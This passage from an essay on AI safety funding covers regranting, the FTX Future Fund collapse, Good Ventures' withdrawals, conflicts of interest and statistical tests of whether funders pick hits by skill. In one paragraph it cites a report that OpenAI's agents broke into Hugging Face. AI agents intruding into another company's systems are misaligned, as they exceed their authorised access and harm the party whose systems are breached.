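| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |

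Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, which had attracted over 1,700 applications. It could also be quick. One regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by Braden Leach, a law student, and recommended a grant so that he could work on biosecurity. The staff approved it within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm's offer. But more than half of the regrantors had not yet made any grants, and eleven grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million of the $31 million. The 110 grants below $50,000 came to $2 million.

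Beckstead and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the regranted money went to projects they would probably have been happy to fund without deferring to the regrantor, so only about $6 million depended on trusting a regrantor's judgment over their own. But without the regrantors, they would not have known about most of the projects. Regranting seems to have helped the fund mainly by finding more projects, and much less by getting it to accept bets its staff would have refused. The staff reached these views within about four months, before most projects had produced anything, and planned a more systematic review for October.

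Manifund has run a smaller programme for AI safety every year since 2023. It reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Many of them worked full-time in the field, at organisations such as Google DeepMind and Apollo Research. Each received at least $100,000, and Manifund encouraged them to make grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to projects that larger funders had not noticed. Grantees could receive the money in less than a week. The Future Fund did not publish its list of regrantors, whereas Manifund names its own and publishes their reasons for each grant. This lets other people check the regrantors' judgment, but it may also discourage regrantors from making grants that could look foolish later.

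Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible, because a researcher may know of two or three excellent projects that need money. By the same reasoning, the researcher's second $100,000 will probably do less good than the first, so Manifund has to expand its regranting programme mainly by finding more people with good judgment. Its more ambitious plan for 2026 would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and start another 20 on $50,000 each.

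### The collapse of the Future Fund

The Future Fund's regranting experiment ended because its source of money failed. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported that the fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. An anonymous source put the unpaid promises at about $90 million, according to Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*.

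Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD at Cambridge that October, relying on a promised grant of $158,000. According to Howcroft, Kettnaker's college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He couldn't, and he left the next day.

The fund had spread its money across 262 grants and investments by June, but Kettnaker had only one funder. The usual argument that a portfolio evens out bad luck applies to the funder, but people who leave a job or start a degree because of a grant can't diversify in the same way. Variety among the projects also doesn't help if the money runs out, because they all lose their funding at once.

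Grantees who had already been paid risked having to give the money back. Under American bankruptcy law, FTX's new managers could try to recover payments made in the 90 days before the filing, and in February 2023 they asked recipients of FTX money to return it. The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* reported that the University of Toronto was preparing to do so. Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid $26,786,503, which was everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. The managers also sought information about $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. By 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without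 going to court, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a post from Open Philanthropy's legal team.

Some months before FTX collapsed, Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down a grant of $7.5 million, and the research organisation MITRE turned down one of $485,000. Neither told Bloomberg News why. It would be unfair to expect most grantees to have discovered the fraud, since Sequoia Capital and a large Canadian pension fund had investigated FTX with far greater resources and still invested in it.

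Open Philanthropy funded some of the stranded projects. It recommended $753,162 to help individuals change careers, and $350,000 for research at the University of Maryland on how neural networks generalise. But when it invited applications from grantees affected by the collapse, it promised nobody funding and said that staff would judge the applications by their usual standard. Karnofsky had just announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022) that this standard would rise. When a large funder disappears, the remaining ones have more good projects to choose from, so it makes sense for them to become more selective, even though more grantees then need their help.

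### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several areas within the causes it supported. It said that these areas made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Its leaders had taken on too many causes to give each one enough attention. They expected to miss significant opportunities, and stressed that they, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

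The announcement did not name the areas. Commenters on the forum thread *An update from Good Ventures* listed wild animal and invertebrate welfare, and research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Another was the rationality community, a movement devoted to clearer thinking. Many of its members worried about AI early on. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the community's main website, LessWrong, wrote that Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money for almost any project involved in building the community, even if there was a strong case for the project on other grounds. Pollock quotes this account in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*.

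Moskovitz explained his reasons in the same thread. He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because energy, attention and political influence were also at stake and were "more finite than capital". He spent some energy on nearly every cause, and found this harder when he lacked conviction, as with insect welfare. He thought he could be convinced that it deserved money that might otherwise help chickens or pigs, but after years of thought he still wasn't. He also feared that work on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films.

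He also felt responsible for grantees he could not know personally. He first tried to be more selective, but his impressions when a grant was made did not predict its outcome well enough. He did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough either, so he withdrew from whole areas. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

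A strictly risk-neutral donor would not turn down a grant merely because it might embarrass him. But Moskovitz's position is partly compatible with maximising expected value, because even a cheap grant can take up attention that would do more good elsewhere, and he wanted to devote more of his attention to AI safety in particular. He objected to answering for work he didn't firmly believe in, which he might have to do even if the grant succeeded. Nothing he wrote suggests that he objected to a high chance of failure.

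Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, replied that Moskovitz didn't have to defend every grant, since the public tolerates billionaires who buy yachts without explaining themselves. He also argued that interest in strange questions had attracted other donors to the field, including Tallinn and Buterin. Moskovitz doubted that those donors had become involved because of Open Philanthropy's grants. Another commenter said that most of the bad press had concerned areas Good Ventures was still funding. If so, the withdrawal probably did little for Good Ventures' reputation, though it would still have saved Moskovitz time and worry.

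Moskovitz hoped other donors would take over the abandoned areas. He had seen FTX's arrival as a sign that the number of large funders was growing, and after its collapse he became preoccupied with how few there were. He thought having Good Ventures as the sole funder was keeping others away, and he accepted much of the responsibility for the time the field had lost.

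## Accountability, personal networks and conflicts of interest

When one funder supplies most of a field's money, its staff get to know many of the people who apply for it. In AI safety, some staff and applicants were friends or housemates before the funding began. Most grantmakers would treat a friendship as a reason to keep someone out of a decision, but Karnofsky thought a hits-based funder had to be less strict.

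### Advice from friends

Karnofsky started from the premise that a few projects account for most of a portfolio's impact. The people best able to recognise those projects early know the subject deeply and tend to know each other. Karnofsky himself belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of helping others, and had made friends who shared that interest. If he had barred his friends from advising him or seeking grants, he would have lost some of the opinions he valued most. Staff who specialised in one cause often had even closer ties to possible grantees, because Open Philanthropy had looked for well-connected people when hiring.

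Concentrated impact alone is not enough to support this argument. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, 20 of them from friends, and only one is a hit. The funder can afford 50 and has no way of ranking them. If every proposal is equally likely to be the hit, the funder has a 50% chance of funding it whether or not it bars friends. But if each friend's proposal is three times as likely as a stranger's to be the hit, a funder that backs all 20 friends and 30 strangers has a 64% chance of funding it, while one that bars friends and backs 50 strangers has a 36% chance. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore depends on friends having better ideas than strangers, or on the funder being better at judging friends' ideas.

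To guard against bias, Holden Karnofsky proposed that Open Philanthropy's staff tell decision-makers about relevant relationships, look for the best counterarguments, and try to understand the main issues themselves instead of relying on friends. They would also ask how a relationship might be distorting their view, and consult colleagues who had no such ties. Even with these precautions, he expected that Open Philanthropy would sometimes want to make a grant that many of its staff's friends supported and few other people found interesting. He thought that refusing such grants would mean missing some of its best opportunities.

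Karnofsky also worried that staff would avoid a promising grant if they expected to have trouble defending it in public, so he separated the public explanation from the decision to fund. Staff argued for a grant in an internal document, and other people wrote the public version after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. The public version was meant to tell readers the grant's main advantages and drawbacks, its premises, the process behind it, and how they could reach a confident view of their own, though it might not convince them. He gave the example of Open Philanthropy's work on macroeconomic policy, which he thought few people funded partly because it was so hard to explain.

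### How a bad bet can look like a good one

Karnofsky acknowledged that a bad idea can look just like a future hit. Even when everyone involved is sincere, outsiders may doubt a grant because it is weak, friends may support it because they like the applicant or share the same assumptions, and the evidence may be thin because nobody has tested the idea.

A friend's support may reveal very little about whether a proposal is good. Suppose 10% of unusual proposals are good, and the funder's friends endorse 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Their endorsement raises the chance that a proposal is good from 10% to only 14%. If an expert with no ties to the applicant endorses half of the good proposals and 5% of the bad ones, the expert's endorsement raises the chance to 53%, but a funder that insisted on it would lose half of the good proposals. Karnofsky worried about that loss. His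 critics worry that without such a test, a funder will pay for many bad proposals and never find out.

Hoffman, who had criticised the OpenAI grant, made a broader charge in 2017, calling effective altruism "self-recommending". He argued that its organisations cited the money and people they had attracted as signs of success, then used that success to attract more. A movement could grow this way for years without anyone checking whether the money had helped.

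Hoffman's charge applies more to a funder that asks for trust than to GiveWell, whose donors can follow the reasoning behind its recommendations. Moskovitz and Tuna were also spending their own money and didn't need a growing movement to supply it. But newcomers and smaller donors take a large funder's choices as a guide, and if its advisers, grantees and admirers all belong to one circle, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people. Hoffman's argument shows that the movement's growth is poor evidence that the grants were good, but it doesn't show that they were bad.

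### What reviewers know about their own field

Medical research offers some evidence on whether insiders' knowledge outweighs their bias. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), a draft of a paper published in 2017, examined almost 100,000 NIH grant applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She measured a proposal's quality by citations to papers that the applicant published on the same topic soon after the review, before any grant money could have affected them. She could measure rejected proposals the same way, because applicants often request money for research they have nearly finished.

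Good scientists get more citations, so reviewers might favour the applicants they cite simply because those applicants are better. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers. The applicants differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent members of the committee, who had more influence than temporary ones. Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as if the application had been a quarter of a standard deviation better. But the committees were also better at telling good proposals from bad ones when a permanent member had cited the applicant.

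Li estimated that if the NIH had treated these applicants as strangers, losing both the favouritism and the knowledge, the quality of the research it funded would have fallen by 2% to 3%. The figure in the final version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), is around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). Li concluded in that version that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

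Her draft includes a model of when a committee should listen to a biased expert. The committee can fund a project or spend the money on an alternative worth U. An unbiased reviewer recommends the project if its expected quality is above U. A reviewer who gets a private benefit B when the project goes ahead recommends it if

expected quality > U − B

The committee knows the reviewer is biased and follows the reviewer's advice only if the recommended projects are still better on average than the alternative. Above a certain level of bias they aren't, so the committee ignores the reviewer and funds nothing in that area.

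Suppose a project's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the alternative is worth 60, and an insider can see the project's quality exactly. A committee that follows an unbiased insider gains an average of 8 points per proposal over always choosing the alternative. If the insider has a bias of 10 points, the gain is 7.5, the same as from following an impartial outsider who can tell only whether a project is in the top half. With a bias of 20 the gain falls to 6, and at 40 it disappears. An insider can therefore be quite biased and still be worth consulting, but an impartial outsider who knows fairly little can be more useful than a strongly biased insider.

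Li's results partly support Karnofsky. Li studied reviewers who cite an applicant's work, which requires some knowledge of it. Living with an applicant could create more bias without adding much scientific knowledge. An NIH committee also has dozens of members who vote anonymously, so one person's favourite needs support from others, while Karnofsky wanted a few people to decide. Li measured average quality by citations, which partly come from the same circle of researchers. A 3% difference in average quality also doesn't show whether close reviewers are better at finding the rare hit.

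Closeness doesn't always lead to favouritism. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own work, perhaps because experts notice more flaws in work they understand. If so, some of the favouritism at the NIH could depend on knowing who the applicant is, and someone advising on a friend's grant always knows that.

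Bias also does harm that a comparison of existing applications can't measure. Li told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural university might look at a "clubby" field and decide not to enter it. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li adds that researchers who expect reviewers to be against them may put less effort into their work and applications. These effects matter a great deal in AI safety, where funders have spent years trying to attract newcomers.

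### Stakes in the companies

AI safety funders also have financial ties to the companies whose products their grantees study. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In early 2025, he and Tuna moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle so that any large return would go to philanthropy. Tuna said they also wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest." Forbes India valued the stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025. The couple have no stake in OpenAI.

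Moving the shares largely removed the couple's chance of personal profit, but the money available for their giving still rises and falls with Anthropic's value. The effect was small in 2025, when the Anthropic stake made up about 2% of the roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and the couple's foundation combined.

Tallinn led the same funding round and had been an early investor in DeepMind. His 2026 grants, listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, include money for METR and Apollo Research, which test AI companies' models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. He therefore funds scrutiny of an industry in which he has invested.

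Karnofsky has a closer tie to Anthropic. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president, and he joined the company himself in 2025, after leaving Open Philanthropy. Other people have moved between the same few institutions. In 2023 Anthropic named the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. They included Christiano, a long-time adviser to Open Philanthropy, and someone who had worked at Open Philanthropy for three years.

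None of these ties proves that anyone made a grant for the wrong reason. An investor may have bought shares in Anthropic because he thought a careful company should be among the leaders, and may fund safety research for the same reason. But that belief could be mistaken, and people with friends and money in the company have less reason to question it. They might pay for plenty of technical research that Anthropic welcomes and be slower to fund a campaign to shut down its largest training runs. The list of grants alone can't show whether this has happened, because a funder could reasonably reject the campaign on its merits.

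Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes a recent case in which OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have a stake in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's chief rivals. A suspicious reader could wonder whether this gave Redwood a reason to be hard on OpenAI, although most of the donors' fortune came from Facebook.

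Stan is more concerned about future donors, many of whom will have made their money from Anthropic or OpenAI shares, and argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. If a donor has $1 billion in one company's shares and a grantee's report lowers the share price by 1%, the donor loses $10 million. The donor could reduce the conflict by selling the shares before making grants, or by letting someone with no stake choose the grantees. Putting the shares in a charity and keeping them there, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, removes the private gain, but the charity still benefits if the company succeeds.

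### The rules at three funders

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers its own staff. The Long-Term Future Fund has used an interim policy written for all of EA Funds. An account of an earlier Survival and Flourishing Fund round describes that fund's procedure.

| Funder | What people must disclose | What happens next | What the public learns about the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Family, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and financial interests, updated at least once a year | The legal team recommends telling the approvers, adding an independent reviewer, or recusal | Usually nothing |
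| Long-Term Future Fund | Any relationship that could seriously bias judgment, without having to specify its type | By default, the person stays out of the discussion and the vote, but can answer questions | Nothing, unless the fund manager chooses to disclose it |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Any conflict with an applicant | The assessors vote on each conflict, and a conflicted assessor can answer questions but not fund the applicant | Usually nothing |

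The two smaller funds try to use what an applicant's friend knows without giving the friend a vote on the grant. This is a sensible response to Li's findings, although a friend who answers questions can still choose what to mention. Coefficient Giving allows more discretion. A staff member with a tie to an applicant may be able to keep investigating the grant if the approvers know about the tie, depending on how strong it is and whether anyone else could investigate.

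The Long-Term Future Fund's policy also makes an exception for applications that only a fund manager with a conflict of interest can evaluate well. The managers first consider sending such an application to another funder. If that is difficult, they prefer a conflicted evaluation to none. In the policy's example, an AI safety researcher lives with the only available grantmaker who understands the work, and the fund might still make the grant after careful discussion. This is Karnofsky's argument on a smaller scale, and in a small field the exception could apply often. When the fund circulated an earlier draft of its rules, one reader objected that a close friendship should always require recusal.

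The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the process favours projects that at least one assessor is excited about, so an applicant whose friend must recuse themselves needs only one other enthusiastic assessor. A good project is therefore unlikely to lose its funding because of a recusal. But if the assessors all belong to the same circle, they can fund each other's friends without breaking any rules.

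Coefficient Giving's staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list or use confidential information to invest. The organisation also discourages them from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they attend as observers instead. In 2017, by contrast, a board seat was the main attraction of the OpenAI grant. The public summary of the policy doesn't mention the investments of the donors who fund the grants that staff recommend.

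### What an outsider can check

Open Philanthropy used to include staff members' relationships with grantees in its public descriptions of grants. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped in August 2017, five months after announcing the OpenAI grant, and removed most earlier disclosures from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important to the case for a grant. Staff still had to disclose ties internally. Open Philanthropy thought some of the disclosures intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees, which is a fair concern when the two are dating or living together. But the change left outsiders unable to tell whether a friend of the grantee had recommended a grant.

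It also fits awkwardly with Open Philanthropy's stated ideals. In *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*, the organisation complains that philanthropists often make key decisions in private, where outsiders can't learn from them or criticise them. Its public descriptions of grants are not independent accounts. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, communications staff draft the text, the grant's investigator approves it, and the grantee sometimes reviews it.

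GiveWell has gone further in its *Relationship Disclosures*, where it names three current staff members who used to work for IDinsight, a research organisation to which it has recommended grants, and identifies a board member who recuses herself from certain decisions. Most of these ties are professional, so publishing them intrudes less on privacy than publishing friendships would.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of its grants, with the recipient, amount and donor of each. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor in its 2026 round, and the list shows that about $3 million of his money was to go to Lightcone, an organisation that Good Ventures had stopped funding. The list doesn't include his reasons, so readers can't tell from it whether he had changed his mind or was accepting the assessors' advice. Readers can also find out that the fund's co-founder, Andrew Critch, is the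 volunteer president of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which was to receive $549,000 in general support that year.

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund named only six of its twelve assessors, because the others had not agreed to be named. It marked grants that an assessor wanted to oppose publicly, which few funders do. One group of six assessors, including Scott Alexander, recommended $90,000 for Manifund, with which Alexander had earlier run a funding round. The announcement doesn't show who supported the grant or who recused themselves, and Alexander may well have stayed out of the decision.

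Outsiders can usually see where all three funders' money went, and sometimes why, but they can seldom see who knew whom. Coefficient Giving could disclose more about this without exposing anyone's private life. It already has lists of its staff's relationships and a legal team that decides what to do about each conflict. Each year it could publish how many grants involved a close tie, how much money they received, and how often it required an independent reviewer or a recusal.

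## Telling good judgment from luck

A funder could disclose every friendship behind its grants without showing that it chooses well. Outsiders could test its judgment by counting its hits. The funder needs the same information, because the sixth premise of hits-based giving is that funders can judge results well enough to correct course. But hits are rare and can take decades to appear, so a funder learns very slowly from its record.

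### How many grants it takes

Suppose 2% of one funder's grants are hits, compared with 4% of another's. If their hits are equally large, the second funder does twice as much good per grant. The number of grants n that a researcher would need from each funder to detect the difference is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives about 1,100 grants from each funder, which would take more than fifty years at twenty grants a year. After 50 grants each, the better funder will have more hits only 61% of the time, with a tie 21% of the time and the worse funder ahead 18% of the time.

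A donor who can't wait for a significant result can still ask which hit rate better predicts the record so far. For k hits in n grants, the likelihood ratio is

(0.04/0.02)^k × (0.96/0.98)^(n − k)

Each hit doubles the odds that the true rate is 4% and not 2%, and each miss lowers them by about 2%.

| Hits in 50 grants | Probability if the rate is 2% | Probability if the rate is 4% | Likelihood ratio |
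|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 13% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 37% | 27% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 19% | 28% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6% | 18% | 3.0 |

Suppose a funder's true hit rate is either 2% or 4%. One hit in 50 grants slightly favours the lower rate, although the funder may well see it as proof of good judgment. Two hits favour the higher rate by only about 1.5 to 1, so a donor who started with even odds should be 60% confident in it. If the true rate is 4%, it will typically take about 380 grants for the evidence to favour that rate by 20 to 1.

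These calculations treat all hits as equal. If hits differ greatly in size, a funder with fewer but larger hits may be better, so the researcher has to compare average impact, which is much noisier. If the two funders' hits have the same average size but vary lognormally, the same rough method requires about 3,200 grants from each funder at σ = 1, and more than 60,000 at σ = 2. One enormous hit can still show that a portfolio was worth its cost, but it is weak evidence that the funder could do it again.

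### Persistence in investment returns

Venture investors at least learn what their companies sold for, so researchers can check whether firms that did well once do well again. In *Private Equity Performance*, Kaplan and Schoar (2005) examined 746 funds, most of them venture funds, and found that a firm that beat the industry with one fund was likely to beat it with the next. Researchers had rarely found this pattern among mutual funds, and when they did, it was mostly because managers who had done badly kept doing badly.

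Later researchers found flaws in the database behind this result. *Has persistence persisted in private equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) used better records and still found persistence in venture capital. When a firm's previous fund finished in the top quarter, its next one did so 45% of the time. Investors can't fully exploit this, because they usually have to commit to the next fund years before the previous one finishes. Harris and colleagues therefore also ranked firms by their results at the time of fundraising. Among venture funds raised after 2000, those from top-quarter firms returned an average of 1.37 times what the same money would have earned in the S&P 500, compared with 1.05 times for those from bottom-quarter firms.

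Some venture firms seem to be better than others, but it is hard to tell which. Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, separated lasting differences between firms from luck and from market conditions shared by overlapping funds. They estimated that a venture firm at the edge of the top quarter has expected returns 6.6 percentage points a year higher than one at the edge of the bottom quarter. Yet a firm whose first five funds put it in the top quarter has only a 37% chance of truly belonging there, compared with 25% for a firm picked at random. An investor would need to see at least 25 funds (500 investments, at 20 companies per fund) to be reasonably certain, and about 95% of the venture firms in the data had managed five or fewer funds.

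### When early success improves later results

A firm can keep succeeding without having better judgment. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) followed American venture firms' investments from 1961 to 2008, about a fifth of which ended with the company going public. For each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments, the share of its later investments that went public was 1.6 percentage points higher. This advantage was about half as large among investments made in the same year, state, industry and stage.

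Nanda and colleagues then isolated the part of a firm's early success that they could predict from how other investors had done in the same places and industries. That part did not depend on the firm's skill at choosing particular companies, yet it predicted later success just as strongly. Successful firms were also no better than others at choosing promising new industries or regions. After their early success, they joined larger groups of investors and bought into companies at later stages, when it was easier to see which ones were promising. Nanda and colleagues concluded that even lucky early success probably gave firms access to better deals. The advantage lasted a decade or more but faded with time.

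A famous philanthropic funder may benefit in the same way. Good applicants approach it first, and its approval helps a project attract staff and other donors. Suppose every project in a field has a 2% chance of becoming a hit, and the funder's approval raises this to 4%. The funder could then choose its grants by lottery and still have twice the hit rate of an unknown funder. The increase is a benefit to the field if the extra staff and money would otherwise have gone to less useful work. If they would have gone to equally good projects, the funder has only moved hits from other funders' portfolios into its own.

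### Judging decisions by their results

People judging a single grant tend to give its outcome too much weight. In Baron and Hershey (1988), *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life but killed 8% of patients. Their average rating of this decision was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

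*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated this experiment with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. It found a larger effect, even among people who said that outcomes should not count. Someone who knows about Resolution's $160 million may similarly overrate the regrantors who backed Timaeus in 2023, even though those regrantors could not have known about it.

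Outcomes are still sometimes fair evidence of good judgment. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably infer something from the result, and that a series of similar decisions can show what the odds were. Both points apply to hits-based giving, because outsiders seldom see a funder's internal reasoning and the funder makes many similar grants.

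A hits-based funder may also make the opposite mistake and excuse every failure as an expected miss. If the funder thought a grant had a 90% chance of failing, its failure is almost no evidence of bad judgment. But a funder that excuses forty such failures one at a time never checks whether the chance of success was really 10%.

### What would count against the approach

Whether a run of failures counts against a funder depends on the hit rate the funder claimed. If it claimed that one grant in ten would be a hit, 29 failures in a row would be surprising, because the chance of that would be below 5% if the claim were true. Fifty failures in a row would be about 70 times as likely with a true hit rate of 2% as with one of 10%. If the funder claimed only one hit in a hundred, it would take 299 failures in a row, as calculated earlier, to be as surprising as 29 are for the one-in-ten claim.

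The funder also has to say in advance what counts as a hit and when it should be visible. Otherwise it can count a respectable paper as a hit, or claim that any failure may still succeed. The test is still possible when hits appear late, but it takes longer. If only half of all hits are recognisable within ten years, a funder that claimed one in ten of its grants would be a hit should begin to doubt that claim after 59 grants that are all at least ten years old and show no hit.

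The reasons for failure matter too. An experiment that gives a negative result may have been a good bet, but a project that collapses because its leader had no time to run it suggests that the funder didn't check the leader's availability.

Pooling many funders' records would test hits-based giving better than one funder's record, since defenders could blame a single failure on that funder's choices. If ten funders each made 50 grants and none found a hit, the result would be hard to reconcile with even a 1% hit rate, provided they chose independently. But AI safety has few large funders, and they share many advisers. Nobody can observe how much a grant reduced the risk of catastrophe, so people would also disagree about which grants were hits. A record in this field could therefore refute a claim that one grant in ten produces some visible achievement, but hardly a claim that one in a hundred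 makes AI much safer.

### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Hits are slow to appear, so a funder might look for earlier signs of good judgment. Open Philanthropy's staff began recording numerical forecasts about their grants in early 2016, and *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports the results across all the organization's causes. By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 had come due and 743 had been scored true or false.

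Most of these forecasts concerned ordinary progress over a few years. One was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by 2018. Others were an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, and a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years.

Forecasters are calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The table groups the counts that Open Philanthropy published.

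| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60–80% | 224 | 67% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Open Philanthropy staff's forecasts were fairly well calibrated, with some overconfidence at the extremes. The staff were much less good at resolution, which means giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. The Brier score, which measures both, is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, and its resolution was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and Prieto wasn't sure that better ones would be worth the time.

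Staff usually scored their own forecasts, and may have chosen easy questions or given themselves the benefit of the doubt. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, many because they concerned active grants that the funder might renew, so the scored ones are not a random sample. Longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as shorter-range ones, but Prieto suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard. Only 13% of all forecasts looked four or more years ahead.

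### Why this may not carry over to hits

A grantmaker who forecasts whether a grantee will hire anyone finds out quickly and can adjust. Forecasting whether a research programme will matter in fifteen years brings no such feedback. It also requires knowledge about the future of AI rather than about how well an organisation is run.

Forecasts of hits also fall at the low end of the table, where there is little evidence. Staff gave the 44 least likely events an average probability of 6%, and five of them happened. If 6% were accurate, five or more would happen about one time in eight, so this could be chance. But if such events really happen 11% of the time, the funder is undervaluing its long shots by almost half.

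A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which grants are more promising. Suppose 2% of grants are hits. A forecaster who gives every grant a 2% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0196. Another forecaster correctly sees that half of the grants have a 4% chance and the rest have none. The second forecaster could double the funder's hit rate, but has a Brier score of 0.0192, which is only slightly better (lower scores are better). Neither score depends on how large the hits are.

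### Milestones and the quality of reasoning

Milestones, such as recruiting a team or publishing a first result, are common enough to compare quickly. If one funder's grantees reach a milestone 70% of the time and another's 50%, a researcher needs only about 90 grants from each to detect the difference. But suppose 4% of grants that reach the milestone become hits, compared with 2% of those that don't. The first funder's hit rate is then 3.4% and the second's is 3.0%, so the first funder's 20-point lead on milestones produces only 13% more hits. To confirm that reaching the milestone doubles the chance of a hit, the researcher would need about 1,100 grants that reached it and 1,100 that didn't. A funder that rewards its staff for milestones will also push them towards projects that are sure to reach some.

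Reviewers can instead assess the reasoning behind a grant, preferably without knowing how it turned out. They can check whether the grantmaker considered the worst plausible outcome, looked for other funders and gave a believable path to a large success. Forecasts help even if they are not very accurate, because they record what the grantmaker expected before anyone knew the result. This kind of review can find careless decisions within months. It is less useful for identifying people who can pick hits, since even the experienced venture partners Kerr and colleagues studied could barely predict which of their own investments would do best.

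## Methods for evaluating a speculative portfolio

A funder that can't yet tell whether its results come from skill or luck still has to choose between proposals and later find out what the funded projects achieved.

### Rough estimates and a funding bar

A cost-effectiveness estimate compares the good a funder expects from a grant with the grant's cost. The funding bar is the lowest value for money the funder will accept, and it should reflect the best other use of the money. Suppose a group asks for $200,000 to train 20 people in AI safety research. All figures in this example are invented.

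| Step | Assumption | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees who become safety researchers | 30% of 20 | 6 researchers |
| Those who would not have done so otherwise | One third | 2 extra researchers |
| Time each spends in the field | 5 years | 10 extra researcher-years |
| Value of their work, compared with an established researcher's | Half | 5 adjusted researcher-years |

The programme costs $40,000 per adjusted researcher-year, excluding the new researchers' salaries. If the funder can already buy a year of an established researcher's work for $150,000, the programme looks nearly four times as good. But at $80,000 a year, salaries for the ten extra years add $800,000. This brings the total to $1 million, or $200,000 per adjusted year, which is more than the established researcher costs. The funder can reasonably leave out the salaries if companies will pay them with money that would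 otherwise have gone to unrelated work, but not if it will have to pay them itself.

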